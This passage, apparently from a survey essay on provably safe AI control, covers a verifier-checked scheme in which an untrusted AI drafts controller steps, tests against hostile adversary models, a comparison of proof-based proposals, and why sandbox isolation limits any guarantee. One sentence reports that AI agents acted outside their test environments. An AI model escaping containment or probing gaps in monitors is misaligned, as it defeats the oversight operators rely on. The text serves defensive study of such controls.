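Some controllers have rules precise enough for a trusted program to check directly, so the AI need not supply a proof. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, study problems such as when to charge a battery and which power stations to switch on. A conventional solver can choose a safe action at every step, but it may be slow. In their method, an AI drafts the next few steps, and a trusted core decides how many to use:

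1. The verifier simulates the draft and stops at the first step that would break a constraint.
2. Among the safe steps that remain, the controller finds the longest opening section that is not too expensive.
3. It carries out that section. If there is none, it calls the solver for a single step.

The cost test uses V̂(s), an estimate of the cost of finishing the job from state s. A section that costs g and leads from s to s′ passes if

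g + V̂(s′) ≤ V̂(s) + τ|V̂(s)|,

where τ is the tolerance. Suppose the estimated cost at the start is 100 and τ is 0.04, so the limit is 104. If four steps cost 30 and leave an estimated 76 to pay, the total is 106 and they fail. If the first three cost 22 and leave 80, the total is 102 and the controller carries them out.

An error in V̂ can waste money but can't cause an unsafe action, because the safety check does not use V̂. Zhou and colleagues prove that every action the controller takes satisfies the constraints, even if the AI is hostile, as long as the verifier works and the solver always has a safe action available.

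Zhou and colleagues tested six language models on the battery problem. Without a check, one model's plans broke a constraint in every episode and another's did so in 98 per cent of episodes. The other four models' plans broke none but cost much more than the solver's. With the check in place, no plan broke a constraint, and every model came closer to the solver's cost. They also built an adversary with full information about the system, designed to cause as many violations as possible. The controller rejected its drafts at every step and called the solver instead, so the attack removed all the time savings but caused no violations.

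On the power-station problem, a small language model made the controller 2.96 times as fast on average over 50 episodes, at a cost 2.1 per cent above the solver's. Total time across the episodes fell by about half.

The theorem predicts no violations, so the experiments are more informative about speed and cost. They used computer models of batteries, buildings and power stations, so they could not reveal differences between the verifier's model and real equipment. The method also suits only problems that people can already solve safely without the AI. If the AI alone could find a safe plan, the controller would have no fallback.

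The cost test limits the harm a hostile AI can do by choosing among valid answers. Zhou and colleagues trained another attacker to find plans that were safe but expensive. It raised costs above those of an ordinary forecasting program, but not beyond the proven bound. The bound gives no protection against harms left out of both the constraints and the cost.

### Engineering the isolation separately

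The proposals give different answers about why people can believe an accepted claim, what harm an accepted program or action can still do, and what limits the AI's other effects:

| Proposal | Support for an accepted claim | Harm still possible after acceptance | Limit on the AI's other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | A small proof checker on secure hardware | Whatever the specification allows | Hardware that refuses unproved code, but the network searching for proofs needs its own container |
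| Dalrymple and colleagues | A verifier, relative to a world model | Whatever the specification or the world model leaves out | Any containment method the builder chooses |
| Carlson | Interactive proofs, if the verifier does the evaluation itself | Whatever the ethical axioms fail to forbid | A sandbox, until the AI passes |
| Moon and Varshney | A machine-checked proof about the framework | Any permitted action, including a manipulative message | Effect exclusivity, which a sandbox has to support |
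| Zhou and colleagues | A direct check of every step | Extra cost up to a limit, and any harm the constraints omit | None, since the AI only drafts plans in their model |

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their test environments.

Supporters of these proposals can reply that isolation is a separate engineering problem. Moon and Varshney recommend running their verified framework inside a sandbox, so that each protects against failures the other does not cover. A container is ordinary software and hardware, so engineers can test it and prove parts of it correct without understanding the AI inside. If the AI's job is to write a program and a proof, the isolation has to last only until it finishes, when the operator can delete the AI and keep the program. An agent that manages somebody's files, by contrast, needs isolation for as long as it works.

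Moon and Varshney correctly add that the gap between their model and the running software does not grow as AI becomes more capable. However, a more capable AI is more likely to find that gap.

The objection to this reply is that the overall guarantee is no stronger than the isolation. Suppose a proof system accepts a false claim with probability 10⁻³⁸, but the container has a 1 per cent chance of failing during the search. The chance that something goes wrong is at least 1 per cent, and a better proof system won't reduce it.

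Kang and Kim explain why the container is hard to get right. A monitor blocks only what passes through it, so relying on a sandbox means showing that every way out passes through the monitor, rather than that the program is safe. If the ways out are few enough to list, engineers can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the deployed system. A proof of safety depends on that match but can't establish it. An adversary will test the match on the real machine, so engineers can't take it as given the way mathematicians can take the definitions behind a theorem.

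The proofs are still useful despite this objection, because even perfect isolation doesn't make an AI's output safe to use. The 2022 forum proposal *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* starts with an AI in a box that can output only a limited amount of text, and uses interactive proofs to decide which of that text people may see.
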